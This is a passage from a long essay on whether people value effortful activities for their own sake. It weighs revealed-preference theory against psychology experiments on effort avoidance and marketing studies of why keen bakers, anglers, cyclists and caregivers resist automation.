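Hausman thinks a preference is a total evaluation, which takes in everything the person considers relevant. If so, Ruth's preference for the dishwasher reflects process value along with the time, the money and the state of the plates. Her choice shows only the result of weighing all of these together, so we can't tell from it how much any one of them mattered to her.

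The philosopher Johanna Thoma thinks the critics have proved less than they suppose. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) concedes that economists must know something about a person's beliefs, because they have to describe her options as she sees them. Thoma argues that they can then go on treating preferences as patterns of choice. This approach is practical because choices are the main data economists have, and they can use them without taking sides on how the mind reaches a decision.

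Beck explains Thoma's proposed rule for describing options, which is to include a feature if the person would choose differently when she believed it was absent. Thoma's companion paper, *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), gives an example that Beck also discusses. A woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. Her choices look inconsistent until we describe the second option as tea before a meeting. By the same rule, washing up on a free evening and washing up with chapter nine unfinished are different options for Ruth if she would do one and not the other.

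Beck replies that we can't tell which features to include without knowing what the person cares about, so we are still relying on motives, even if we don't call them that. This seems a little too strong. An observer could discover that free evenings matter to Ruth by watching how she spends them. But the observer would probably think to check only after guessing at a motive.

Even if Thoma is right, the defence doesn't help the skeptic much. It lets economists avoid committing to any view about the motives behind a choice, but the skeptic's conclusion is about motives. It also means that Ruth's use of the dishwasher on busy evenings reveals only what she prefers on busy evenings. We would need to see what she does on a free evening before saying anything more general.

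Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, defends the theory on other grounds, arguing that an explanation can succeed by fitting many facts into one pattern, without naming a cause. Beck disagrees about causes but also thinks preferences explain large sets of choices better than single ones. On either view, we learn more from a person's choices in varied circumstances than from her owning a dishwasher.

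### What remains of the skeptic's argument

Part of the skeptic's argument still holds. When someone uses a tool that does a task no better than she would, and she understands what she is choosing, her choice puts an upper limit on the task's process value. How informative this limit is depends largely on what else she could do with her time. The limits below are for a machine that saves half an hour and costs 75 cents a load.

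| Value of the best other use of an hour | An hour of washing up is worth less than |
|---|---|
| $1 | −$0.50 |
| $5 | $3.50 |
| $12 | $10.50 |
| $30 | $28.50 |

The best evidence that people don't value effort comes from those who have plenty of time and use a labour-saving tool anyway. Becker observed that unemployed workers give up less by spending time on things, which is why they are more likely to go fishing or watch television. Someone whose spare hour is worth only $1 would have to dislike washing up for a dishwasher to be worth running. If a retired man with nothing planned for the afternoon still puts half an hour's worth of plates in the dishwasher, he probably sees little value in washing them himself.

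Krueger (2007) provides some evidence of this kind on a larger scale. It found that the share of time people spend on "mundane chores" such as ironing fell over four decades, while time on "neutral downtime" such as television rose. Giving up ironing for television would show that people care very little about ironing only if they hardly cared about the programmes. An hour of television may be worth a great deal to someone after a day's work, though some viewers may also wish that they had switched off sooner.

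An observer can narrow the range further by comparing choices the same person makes at different times. Suppose Ruth uses the machine on working days, when an hour is worth $12 to her, and washes up by hand on holiday, when an hour is worth $8. Her working-day choice shows that she values washing up at less than $10.50 an hour, and her holiday choice shows that she values it at $6.50 or more. This works only if she values washing up equally on both occasions, and she may well find it more pleasant when she isn't in a hurry.

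Values can also change after people adopt a tool. *A Theoretical Framework For The Measurement Of Well‐Being* (Juster, Courant and Dow, 1981) suggests that the satisfaction people get from activities may adapt to their constraints, so new constraints can change their preferences. A driver who once enjoyed finding her way may get worse at it after years of following an app, and then find it merely stressful. She would truthfully say that she doesn't miss it. This weakens the skeptic's suggestion that people who lost interest in mental arithmetic once they had calculators never valued it much, because their indifference may result from having the calculator. The upper limit applies only to what the task was worth to them when they made the choice.

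None of this puts an upper limit on what Ruth's novel is worth to her, because she hasn't given it to a chatbot to write. A chatbot could save her hundreds of hours at almost no cost, so p/h is close to zero, but she writes the book herself. If she believed the chatbot's novel would be as good as hers, her refusal would show that an hour of writing is worth at least as much to her as anything else she could do with the time. But she may expect to write a better book, in which case the result could be her reason for refusing.

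## Do people also choose effort when an easier way is open?

Ruth's refusal to let a chatbot write her novel is hard to interpret, because she may expect to write a better one herself. We could learn more from a choice between a hard way and an easy way of reaching the same result in the same time. Psychologists have offered people such choices in the laboratory, and most people lean towards the easy way. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes give up time and money to do the harder thing.

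### The evidence that people avoid effort

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work". He proposed that if two actions bring the same reward equally often, an animal will gradually learn to choose the one that takes less work. Nearly all the evidence for the law concerned physical work until Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, tested it on mental work.

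The researchers used a "demand selection task", in which people repeatedly choose between two options that demand different amounts of thought. In the first experiment, 43 people picked a card from one of two decks on a screen 500 times. Each card showed a number. If the number was blue, they had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck the colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time. In the other it matched only 10% of the time, so anyone using that deck had to keep switching between the two questions. The researchers didn't mention this difference. On average, people chose the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one.

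Several other explanations for choosing the easier deck are unlikely. Participants expected to work for an hour whatever they chose, so they couldn't have hoped to get home sooner. Fourteen of them made mistakes at a higher rate on the easier deck and still chose it 80% of the time, so they weren't just avoiding mistakes. Twelve said they had never noticed a difference between the decks, yet chose the easier one 71% of the time, so they probably weren't trying to please the researchers.

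People even gave up time to avoid effort. In another of the experiments, players could win a game by either filling a board with pieces or clearing it. Sometimes the number of pieces jumped so that the opposite strategy became quicker, but switching took thought. Players stuck with the slower strategy after 43% of these jumps, although they chose it at the start of only 34% of comparable games.

Other researchers have found the same preference. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the easier option 65% of the time. Those with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more, so being unable to cope with the harder option doesn't seem to be the only reason people avoid it. *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* used a different pair of tasks, and its 50 participants chose the easier one on about 87% of trials.

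*Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, by Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, reviews experiments in which participants gave up money, and even accepted physical pain, to avoid the hardest versions of the N-back task. In this task, people watch a stream of letters and say whether each one matches the letter a set number of places earlier.

The card experiment is better evidence for the skeptic than dishwasher sales. The harder deck took no more time or money and produced nothing that the easier deck didn't, so a preference between them has to be about the work itself. But two-thirds is only a tendency. When Kool and colleagues gave 16 people subtraction problems with or without carrying, seven reliably preferred the easier problems, nine had no reliable preference, and none reliably preferred the harder ones.

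It also matters that the tasks were pointless. Someone who sorts purple numbers from blue ones doesn't learn or make anything she cares about. Ruth would probably choose the easier deck too, but that would tell us very little about whether she values the effort she puts into her novel.

Researchers also disagree about why mental effort is unpleasant. One theory is that a demanding task takes up mental resources that people could use for something else, such as daydreaming. If so, someone might avoid the harder deck because she wants to think about her weekend, much as Ruth uses the dishwasher because she wants to write. Otto and colleagues think this theory can explain why harder versions of the N-back task feel worse, but only if people can still daydream somewhat during the easier ones.

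### Does effort feel bad?

Choices alone don't show how effort feels. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 tasks, from sorting images to flying a simulated fighter plane. After each task, people filled in a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. One question asked how hard they had to work to reach their level of performance, and another asked how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt.

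Tasks that took more effort were more frustrating. On a scale of 0 to 100, each extra point of average effort went with about 0.85 points more frustration. David and colleagues tested fifteen factors that might weaken the link, including education, work experience, feedback and freedom to decide how to do the task. Only region made a significant difference. The link was weaker in studies from Asia than in those from Europe or North America, but still clear. David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant, and suggest that people play chess "despite the effort, not because of it".

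Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, dispute this conclusion. They argue that the question about effort measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely someone is thinking. They also doubt that the studies included thinking that people had started for themselves. For that kind of thinking, theories of intrinsic motivation predict that more effort goes with less frustration.

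There is some evidence for the first objection. *Measuring subjective mental effort as an aversive and enjoyable phenomenon (2025)* asked 902 people to read difficult passages and then report separately how much effort the task had demanded and how much they had put in. People who said the task demanded more tended to report unpleasant feelings, while those who said they had put in more tended to report pleasant ones. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* found a similar split between the effort a task requires and the effort a person gives. Neither result proves that giving effort causes pleasure, because people may put more into a passage they already like, or may decide afterwards that effort they chose to make must have been worthwhile.

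David and colleagues anticipated the second objection. They point out that even paid participants should enjoy a task more when they can make their own decisions, and they found no sign that this weakened the link. This reply isn't fully convincing, because choosing a route through a driving simulator is different from choosing to use the simulator in the first place.

People absorbed in a task may also stop noticing effort. *When do we experience effort?* describes someone who starts a difficult book for her book club and keeps thinking how much easier it would be to watch television. Half an hour later she can't put it down, and reading no longer feels like an effort. If she filled in the questionnaire then, she might report little effort and little frustration although the book was no easier, and some of the best hard work would then be recorded as easy.

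Even if David and colleagues are right about how effort feels, their view supports the skeptic's case less than it seems to. They think chess players put up with the effort for other rewards, including mastery and challenge. A player can't get those rewards by having a computer choose her moves. So playing can have a high process value for her even if she dislikes every minute of concentration.

### The effort paradox

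Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) coined the term "effort paradox" for the fact that people both avoid effort and value it. They argue that people value a result more when they have worked for it, as when someone is fond of a wobbly bookcase because she built it. They also argue that effort can be rewarding in itself, so people choose some activities, such as climbing mountains and running ultra-marathons, because they are hard. *Effort paradox redux* (Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, 2025) restates the view that effort is both unpleasant and valued.

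Only the second claim is about process value. The woman with the bookcase may have hated building it and now be persuading herself it was worth the trouble, which psychologists call effort justification. This could explain why she keeps the bookcase, but it doesn't easily explain why she chose to build it, unless she expected to feel this way afterward.

*Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* gives a reason to take effort justification seriously. Working to earn rewards for themselves made people value those rewards more afterwards, while working to earn them for someone else made people value them less. If people simply liked effort, we might expect it to add value in both cases.

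Still, effort can matter to people even if its value shows up only in the result. Erik Bijleveld, who co-wrote the review concluding that mental effort is unpleasant, told Radboud University that generative AI could spare people a lot of annoying mental work without making their lives more enjoyable, because results that take less effort are also less rewarding. Someone who always accepted help could therefore have more pleasant working days but care less about what she produced.

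The paradox may also be smaller than its name suggests. Neuroscience News reports an argument that people dislike wasting effort, but don't dislike effort in general. On this view, people treat effort like money, which they willingly spend on things they want but hate to waste. Supporters point out that children of about six smile more after succeeding at a hard task than at an easy one. That is evidence that difficulty makes success more enjoyable, although the children were smiling about their success, not the work. The theory fits the card experiment well, since all the extra effort on the harder deck was wasted.

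### Can people learn to prefer effort?

People may come to value effort because it has been rewarded before. The psychologist Robert Eisenberger called this learned industriousness. In one of his experiments, which David and colleagues describe, five rats had to run back and forth along an alley five times for each reward, while another five rats had to do it only once. The rats that had worked harder then put more effort into a new task, pressing a lever.

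*Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, 2022) tested whether rewarding people for effort leads them to choose harder tasks later. In the laboratory, 121 participants did memory tasks while researchers used cardiovascular measurements to gauge their effort. One group's reward depended on this measured effort, not on how well they did. Everyone then chose the difficulty of some maths problems, knowing that they would get no further reward. The group rewarded for effort tended to choose harder problems. Online experiments with another 1,457 people also supported the effect.

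This is some of the best experimental evidence for process value, because the second task offered no money for either easy or hard problems. But people may instead have chosen harder problems because being rewarded for effort suggested that the researchers approved of it, or made them more confident about difficult problems. A preference for harder maths a few minutes after the training also may not last until the next day.

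The effect may not be very general either. Lin, Westbrook and colleagues (*An experimental manipulation of the value of effort*, 2024) also rewarded people for choosing harder tasks, but found only mixed evidence that this led them to choose harder versions of an unrelated, unrewarded task. So it is too early to say that a short course of rewards can teach people to like hard work.

Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) followed up on the work by Clay and colleagues by testing whether people who learn to seek effort also enjoy it. In *The pleasure of effort*, they studied the facial responses of 194 people before, during and after a demanding task, and report that cognitive challenges triggered signs of pleasure. Facial responses are harder to fake than ratings, but someone may smile during a hard problem because she is about to solve it, which is partly pleasure in the result.

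Ratings of enjoyment are even weaker evidence of what people would choose. In *Breaking Procrastination Down*, people who split a task into smaller parts and rewarded themselves rated their enjoyment of the effort at 5.39 on average, compared with 4.67 in a control group. But they didn't choose between an easy task and a hard one, so we can't tell whether they would have sought out more effort.

Some people choose harder tasks without any training. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* accounted for each participant's skill and offered two fairly similar levels of difficulty. Participants were indifferent overall, though some preferred the harder level. This suggests that the strong preference for ease in other experiments depends partly on how much the options differ in difficulty.

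But a task that looks hard to a researcher may not be hard for everyone. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most people strongly preferred the easier task, but some sometimes chose the harder one, especially when it might earn them a larger reward. How much the harder task slowed a person down helped predict whether they chose it, so some people who seemed to like effort may have just been good at the task.

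### Parents whose time is expensive

Laboratory tasks are usually short, and participants rarely have much at stake. Parents, by contrast, spend years choosing how much effort to put into something they care about a great deal. If they treated childcare as just another chore, we would expect the highest-paid parents to do the least of it, because they give up the most pay for each hour and can best afford to hire help.

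Guryan, Hurst and Kearney (2008), in *Parental Education and Parental Time with Children*, found the opposite in American time diaries. Mothers with a college degree spent about 4.5 hours a week more on childcare than mothers with a high school education or less, although the college-educated mothers also did more paid work. More educated people spent less time on housework. They also had less leisure, so having more free time doesn't explain their extra childcare.

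If a mother could earn $40 an hour, the extra 4.5 hours a week would cost her $180 in lost earnings, or more than $9,000 a year. An economist who knew only that she hands over housework when her time becomes more valuable would wrongly expect her to do the same with childcare.

This doesn't show that she values the activity apart from its result. She may see it as an investment in the child's education and later income, as in Ramey's theory that American parents are competing for college places. The diaries are some evidence that this isn't the full explanation. More educated parents spent more time on all four kinds of childcare that Guryan and colleagues counted: basic care, education, play and travel. Some of that care, such as bathing a child, probably won't help the child get into a better college. But a parent who sees childcare as an investment could still believe that every hour with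 an educated parent does a child some good.

Parents may also doubt that they can buy an equally good result. A cleaner can leave a kitchen as clean as its owner would, but a nanny can't give a child time with her mother. Social pressure could matter too, if educated parents are more likely to live among people who judge them by how much they do for their children.

To isolate process value, we would need to know whether parents would still want to bathe their children and read them bedtime stories if they were sure someone else could do it just as well for the child. Time diaries don't record this, but they do show that people don't hand over every task as their time becomes more valuable, and that the same person can treat two kinds of unpaid work at home very differently.

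### Mountains, and easier ways up them

In *Because It Is There* (1999), the economist George Loewenstein used climbers' accounts to argue that mountaineers don't fit the usual economic picture of people seeking pleasant experiences. The climbers describe long stretches of cold, exhaustion, fear and boredom, with little enjoyment even at the top. Yet they spend heavily to go, and the journalist Jon Krakauer reported that clients paid as much as $65,000 each for guided attempts on Everest in 1996.

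Health doesn't explain why people climb Everest, since thin air and frostbite harm the body and some climbers die. Nor does fitness alone explain why people run ultra-marathons, because a runner who wanted only to be fit could stop much sooner. A few professional climbers make a living from Everest, but clients pay to climb it, so money isn't their reason.

Status is much harder to rule out. Climbing a famous mountain impresses people, and Loewenstein thought climbers were partly motivated by the wish to impress others and themselves. Other people's behaviour can also raise someone's effort. Twelve studies by Zohar and Inzlicht, with 1,957 participants, found that people exerted themselves more when the norm was high effort, but not less when it was low (summarised in Lewis, 2026, *Inside the Mind*). A climber surrounded by other climbers may therefore work harder than she would alone, without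 valuing the work any more.

The other motives Loewenstein described were the wish to finish what one has started, the wish for mastery, and the search for meaning. The wish to finish concerns a result, and it can be strong enough to keep people climbing towards a summit when they ought to turn back. Mastery and meaning are closer to process value. They are also partly results, but unusual ones, because a climber can get them only by climbing and not by taking a helicopter to the summit.

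Everest is a poor test in one respect, because paying clients have no easy way to the top. Snowdon, the highest mountain in Wales, has had a railway to its summit since 1896, and large numbers of people still walk up. They get the same view as the passengers, so the view can't be why they walk. But walkers save the fare and get some exercise, and they may enjoy telling their friends about the climb. Walking up would be better evidence that people value effort if the train were free, though exercise and the wish to tell friends could still explain it.

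A crossword comes closer to isolating process value. Suppose someone does one alone on a train, with the answers printed at the back of the book, and then throws the book away. She could copy the answers in two minutes and nobody would know. The finished grid is worth nothing, and she gets no exercise or pay. She may hope to keep her mind sharp, but if she would do the crossword without that hope, she must want the solving itself.

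She might well choose the easier deck in the card experiment, and that wouldn't be inconsistent. Hull's law applies to two ways of getting the same reward, but for her, copying the answers doesn't bring the same reward as working them out.

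## Do people treat the activities central to their lives differently?

The main reply to the skeptic is that most people hand over chores but keep doing the things that matter most to them. For example, someone might use a dishwasher every night but would never copy the answers to a crossword. Marketing researchers have tested a similar claim, partly to find out why products such as cooking machines don't appeal to keen cooks.

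### Why a machine might replace some activities and not others

If Downes and Mines are right that people wouldn't miss washing dishes the way a painter would miss painting, a painter should readily accept a machine that washes dishes but turn down one that paints.

In *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, a chapter of a 1984 book, the philosopher Albert Borgmann gave a fuller account of what machines leave out by comparing a wood stove with central heating. The stove gave a family warmth, a place to gather and jobs to do. The mother built the fire, the children kept the firebox full and the father cut the wood. Central heating supplies only warmth. Borgmann called it a "device", meaning something that delivers one product while hiding its machinery and requiring almost nothing of its user. He granted that people often found the work around the stove a burden.

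In *The Moral Complexion of Consumption*, Borgmann (2000) calls things with a life and dignity of their own, such as mountains, works of art and playing fields, "focal things". Devotion to them is a focal practice. At a family dinner, the focal things are the food and its setting, and the practices include cooking, gathering round the table and talking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* explains that focal practices are more than enjoyable hobbies and often involve tedium, hard work and discomfort, so Ruth's bad mornings with chapter nine would count as part of one. A focal practice is much like a core project, though it can be as humble as a nightly dinner.

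Borgmann wanted people to accept devices in some areas of life and make room for focal practices in others, which is roughly how Ruth lives. But he is hard to cite in support of the claim that people protect what matters to them, because he feared that they don't. Families gave up the stove even though it was the centre of the house, and he thought microwaved dinners in front of the television were displacing the family meal. If he was right, people sometimes give up central activities without noticing what they are losing.

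Achterhuis (2002), in *Borgmann, Technology and the Good Life? and the Empirical Turn*, doubts that anyone can make more than a "hortatory" case for focal practices. He is a devoted runner and was delighted to find philosophy that discussed running, but he sees no way to show that other people should choose such activities. He also thinks running fits perfectly well into a technological culture.

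We also can't use Borgmann's examples, which include running, cooking and playing music, to determine what is central to a particular person. Many people are no more devoted to cooking dinner than to doing laundry. To test the reply, researchers have to find out which activities are central to each person they study.

### Drivers, cyclists, bakers, anglers and cooks

In *Man Versus Machine*, Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni (2018) report six studies of how people's identities affect their choice of automated products. They use "identity" to mean a label people apply to themselves, such as "cyclist" or "baker". They expected people with a strong identity to resist a machine that stopped them from crediting the result to their own skill or effort.

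The first study was about cars. The researchers asked about 2,400 Americans how far they agreed with three statements, including "I am really into driving", mixed in with questions about other hobbies. Two to six months later, they asked 150 of these people what kind of car they owned. All 150 could drive a manual, had bought their car new and had chosen it themselves. The last condition avoids a problem with household appliances, which one person may buy for another to use.

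About 77% of participants owned an automatic, but keener drivers were more likely to own a manual. Each extra point on the seven-point identity scale was associated with about one-third higher odds of owning a manual. The link remained when the researchers controlled for skill with a manual gearbox and beliefs about which type performed better or broke down less, so keen drivers weren't choosing manuals only because they thought them better cars. This is the only one of the six studies to use real purchases, but just 35 or so participants owned manuals, and the link with identity was barely statistically significant.

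The second study was an experiment with 338 Dutch students, nearly all of whom had cycled for more than ten years. Some spent five minutes writing about what Dutch cycling culture meant to them, while others wrote about flowers. They then imagined buying a bicycle and said whether they would accept a free battery to help with the pedalling. 66% of those who had written about cycling said they would accept it, compared with 78% of those who had written about flowers.

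Leung and colleagues argue that the first group didn't refuse the battery just because they enjoyed pedalling more, since a rider with a battery still has to pedal and can switch the assistance off. However, writing for five minutes doesn't turn students into keen cyclists. It may have reminded them what a proper Dutch cyclist is supposed to do, and some may have answered accordingly.

#### Why bakers accepted one machine and resisted another

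In the third study, about 400 Americans imagined that they were planning to make a loaf of bread and could borrow a machine from a neighbour. Half also imagined being keen amateur bakers who were proud of their baking. For some participants, the machine was a bread machine, which does everything once the ingredients are in, and for others it was one that only kneads the dough. Participants rated their willingness to borrow it from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely).

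| Machine | Imagined keen bakers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Bread machine | 0.12 | 1.52 |
| Dough kneader | 1.08 | 1.25 |

The imagined bakers were much less willing than the others to borrow the bread machine, but about equally willing to borrow the kneader. Leung and colleagues explain the difference by whether a baker can still take credit for the bread. Kneading is repetitive and almost anyone can do it, so a baker who leaves it to a machine can still credit her own skill for good bread. Participants agreed that this was harder with the bread machine. Among the imagined bakers, those who felt most strongly that a machine made it harder to take credit were the least willing to borrow one, while among the others this feeling made little difference.

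We would expect this if the reply is right, since a baker has no objection to machines as such and only wants to keep the part of the work that makes her a baker. But a score of 0.12 means that the imagined bakers were on average indifferent to the bread machine rather than opposed to it. The bread machine also does more of the job than the other machine, because it bakes the dough as well as kneading it, so people may have been objecting to losing the whole activity rather than the skilled part.

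#### Giving up fish

Of the six studies, the fourth best separates the activity from its result. Some of the 305 participants imagined that fishing was an important part of who they were, although they weren't particularly good at it. Everyone then chose between an ordinary rod and one that hooks a fish automatically while nobody is holding the rod. Among those who imagined that fishing was important to them, 45% chose the automatic rod, compared with 61% of the others.

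Participants generally expected the automatic rod to catch more fish, so those who refused it were willing to catch fewer. The imagined anglers also cared more about knowing that they had caught fish through their own skill, and this explained part of the difference in choices. Beliefs about their own expertise, which rod was more enjoyable and which would catch more fish did not help explain the difference. However, the researchers asked these questions after people had chosen, so some participants may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

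An angler can't get credit for a fish that a machine caught, just as a climber can't gain mastery by riding in a helicopter. So although wanting credit sounds like wanting a result, an angler who turns down a rod that would fill her bucket faster must want something that only her own fishing can give her.

#### The same cyclist on different days

In the fifth study, everyone imagined being a keen cyclist who was buying a new bicycle. Those who wanted it for weekend excursions took the free battery 57% of the time. Those who wanted it for a ten-mile commute through a congested city took it 80% of the time. (The paper's summary table gives 406 participants, but the reported statistics fit the 200 in its description of the method.)

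Leung and colleagues conclude that keen cyclists resist automation only when they cycle for reasons of identity. This is plausible, but the researchers also told the commuters that their goal was to get to work as quickly as possible. Saving a minute matters more on the way to work than on a pleasure ride, so even someone with no cycling identity might want the battery more for commuting.

In the last study, 402 business students each rated one of three cooking products. One was an ordinary set of pans, knives and other tools. The other two were the same nine-in-one cooking machine with different descriptions. In one description, the machine completed the whole process at the touch of a button. In the other, the cook did the cooking with the machine's guidance and could set the time, temperature and speed and recreate family recipes.

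Students who identified more strongly with cooking liked the ordinary set more and the push-button machine less. When the description left the cook in charge, how strongly they identified with cooking made no clear difference to how much they liked the machine. So the same students might accept or dislike a machine depending on whether it seemed to use their skills or replace them. However, the researchers measured identity after showing the advertisement, which could have influenced how students described themselves.

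### Chores can be meaningful too

De Bellis, Johar and Poletti (2023), in *Meaning of Manual Labor Impedes Consumer Adoption of Autonomous Products*, found that some people draw meaning from housework, and that these people are less keen on machines that do all of it. This complicates the reply, because it shows that people find meaning in chores as well as in things like painting and baking.

The researchers first surveyed 1,004 people chosen to represent the Swiss population. On average, respondents rated how meaningful they found manual tasks such as cooking and cleaning at about 4.7 out of 7, so this attitude isn't rare. They also rated automated and conventional versions of products such as cleaning and cooking devices, knowing that three respondents would win a product they had rated highly. People who found manual tasks more meaningful had a slightly weaker preference for the automated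 versions, but differences in meaning accounted for only about 1% of the variation in preferences.

The researchers also compared this sample with more than 8,000 owners of a cooking machine. The owners found manual tasks less meaningful than the sample did, with an average of 4.29. People who care less about cooking may be more likely to buy the machine, or owners may come to care less once they have it.

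An experiment with 728 Americans gives better evidence that meaning affects how people judge a machine. Participants remembered a manual task that either had or hadn't been meaningful to them, then rated a device for cleaning floors or mowing lawns. Those who had remembered a meaningful task rated a fully automatic device lower, at 5.01 out of 7 compared with 5.56. The two groups' ratings did not differ reliably when the device left part of the work to its owner.

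De Bellis and colleagues then asked 405 people how much various chores defined who they were, before showing them any products. On a seven-point scale, cooking averaged 3.95, washing dishes 3.04, vacuuming 2.85 and mowing the lawn 2.25. Remembering a meaningful task again lowered people's ratings of fully automatic machines, by about as much for dishes as for cooking. The fully automatic dishwasher was imaginary and could also clear the table and put the plates away, but ratings of an ordinary dishwasher didn't fall.

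This complicates the contrast between washing dishes and painting. Someone may find washing up meaningful without seeing it as part of who she is, as Ward-Jackson did when she rented a house without a dishwasher. The skeptic is therefore wrong to assume that chores have no process value, and defenders concede too much when they say that nobody would miss chores.

But the meaning people find in chores seems fairly easy to replace. In their final study, de Bellis and colleagues asked 698 people to divide 100 points between manual and mental tasks according to how much meaning each gave them. About two weeks later, they chose between a robot vacuum cleaner and an ordinary one. Among those who read a plain description of the robot, the share choosing it was about five percentage points lower for every ten extra points given to manual tasks. Among those whose description added that the robot would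 leave time for more meaningful things than cleaning, the points given to manual tasks made no detectable difference.

Opportunity cost could explain this result. The added line reminded people that they had better uses for the time, which is a good reason to give up something they value a little. It didn't say that vacuuming was meaningless.

A core project should be harder to replace in this way. If someone told Ruth that a chatbot would free her mornings for things more meaningful than her novel, she would probably just be puzzled. The researchers in these studies didn't test this, but it would be a useful experiment. If a similar sentence persuaded committed bakers to buy bread machines, baking would look much more like vacuuming than the reply implies.

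### Caring for other people

Raising a child is a core project for many parents, and some of the work is exhausting. *Consumers Value Effort over Ease When Caring for Close Others* (Garcia-Rada, Steffel and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments on whether people want to make such work easier. The researchers found that people feel like better caregivers when they put in more effort, because effort shows love whether or not it improves the care.

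In one experiment described in The Conversation, 251 students sent their grandparents a card to cheer them up. The researchers told half of them to pick a ready-made card and the other half to make one with markers, stickers and glitter. Those who sent a ready-made card felt guiltier and less dedicated to their families. Because the students were told which kind of card to send, the experiment shows how they felt about the effort but not whether they would have chosen it.

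In another experiment, people baking cookies during the COVID-19 pandemic could choose to mix the dough by hand or use frozen dough. Those baking to comfort a partner were over 20% more likely to mix it by hand than those baking to comfort themselves. According to Consumer Researcher's *Why Consumers Value Effort in Caregiving*, the two methods made exactly the same cookies, so better cookies can't explain the difference. Neither can a general liking for mixing dough, because that would apply equally to people baking for themselves.

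The effect was strongest when people were giving emotional support and when they were close to the person they were helping. In a Texas A&M article (2026), Garcia-Rada says it also appears in short-term care, such as looking after a sick spouse or a friend going through a rough time.

Guilt could explain some of this. The researchers read 675 comments on social media posts about the SNOO, a crib that automatically rocks a crying baby back to sleep, and 40% of them were negative. Many commenters called parents who would buy it lazy. A parent who expects comments like these may get up at three in the morning to rock her baby so that she doesn't feel like a bad mother, even if she sees no value in the rocking. Her choice would then reflect a rule she feels bound by, as in Sen's idea of commitment, rather than something she wants to do.

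The researchers also ran two social media advertisements for the crib. One promised sleep "with ease", and the other read, "You give the XOXOs, SNOO gives the ZZZs." Twice as many people clicked on the second. Clicking on an advertisement isn't the same as buying the crib, but the result suggests that many parents don't object to a machine doing the rocking, as long as they still give the love. A parent can treat caring for her baby as a core project and still be glad to hand over part of the work.

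### How far does this support the reply?

Together, these studies are good evidence that people don't treat every task alike. A keen baker may welcome a machine that kneads dough but be unenthusiastic about one that makes the whole loaf, and a keen cyclist may want an electric bike for commuting but not for weekend rides. Someone who looked only at the kneading and the commute would badly underestimate how much these people value doing things themselves.

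Status can't easily explain these choices, because participants in most of the studies were answering anonymously about purchases they would never make. But this also means they gave up nothing real. A person who imagines being a proud baker may report what she thinks a proud baker ought to say, and Leung and colleagues acknowledge that such scenarios can measure people's theories about behaviour rather than their actual behaviour.

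The skeptic can also point out that identity changed only a minority of choices.

| Choice | With identity motive | Comparison group | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free battery, Dutch students | 66% | 78% | 12 |
| Automatic fishing rod | 45% | 61% | 16 |
| Free battery, imagined keen cyclists | 57% | 80% | 23 |

In both bicycle studies, most people with the identity motive still took the battery. Even the imagined anglers, who were the most resistant, chose the automatic rod nearly half the time. In the car market, Spyker, a small Dutch maker of cars for driving enthusiasts, refused for years to offer automatic gearboxes but gave in because the refusal was hurting its sales in China.

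The battery results are less damaging to the reply than they look. A cyclist who accepts a free battery still cycles, and she can leave it off except when she is tired. She gives up very little by accepting it, so her choice is weak evidence that she doesn't care about pedalling.

The study of cooking and dishes by de Bellis and colleagues gives the skeptic a better argument. The same people rated machines for both tasks, and they had said that cooking defined them more. They generally preferred fully automatic machines to partly automatic ones. The researchers found no reliable sign that this preference was weaker for cooking, though we would expect it to be if people protect the activities that define them. But the average rating for how much cooking defined them was 3.95 out of 7, which suggests that cooking wasn't central to most of these people's lives.

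The same doubt applies to most of the evidence. The imagined angler hasn't necessarily fished for years, and many of the Dutch students cycle only because it is a cheap way to get around. If even a weak or imaginary identity changes 12 to 23 choices in every hundred, a project someone has built her life around might change many more. That is a reasonable guess, but none of these experiments tested it, for example by offering a novelist a finished novel.

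### Does "core" just mean whatever people haven't given up yet?

The reply becomes circular if its defenders relabel an activity as a chore whenever someone gives it up. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how central an activity is before they observe the choice. Leung and colleagues did this by asking drivers how attached they were to driving months before asking about their gearboxes. The delay made people unlikely to adjust their answers to match their cars. The result could also have gone against the reply, if keen drivers had been just as likely to own automatics as everyone else.

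But these drivers already owned their cars when they answered the first survey. Someone who bought a manual because it was cheap might have grown to love changing gear and only then started to think of herself as a keen driver, in which case the choice would have produced the identity. De Bellis and colleagues avoided this problem in their vacuum cleaner study by measuring meaning two weeks before they offered the choice, but they asked about manual tasks in general, not how central cleaning was to each person.

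A better test would combine the strengths of both. Researchers could ask people to rank ten regular activities by how much each matters to who they are, and to say which parts of each they would least like to lose. Without the second question, a defender could excuse any choice by saying that the baker had handed over only the unimportant part of baking. Some weeks later, the researchers could privately offer each person free tools that did these tasks as well as she could and saved similar amounts of time, then record which ones she still used a year later.

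Suppose people handed over 72% of their lowest-ranked activities. If they also handed over about 70% of their highest-ranked ones, the reply would be wrong, because centrality would make almost no difference. If they handed over only 20%, the reply would be largely right. A figure of 60% would resemble the bicycle results. People would treat their central activities a little differently but still give up most of them, and the skeptic could fairly say that the professed attachment was usually weak.

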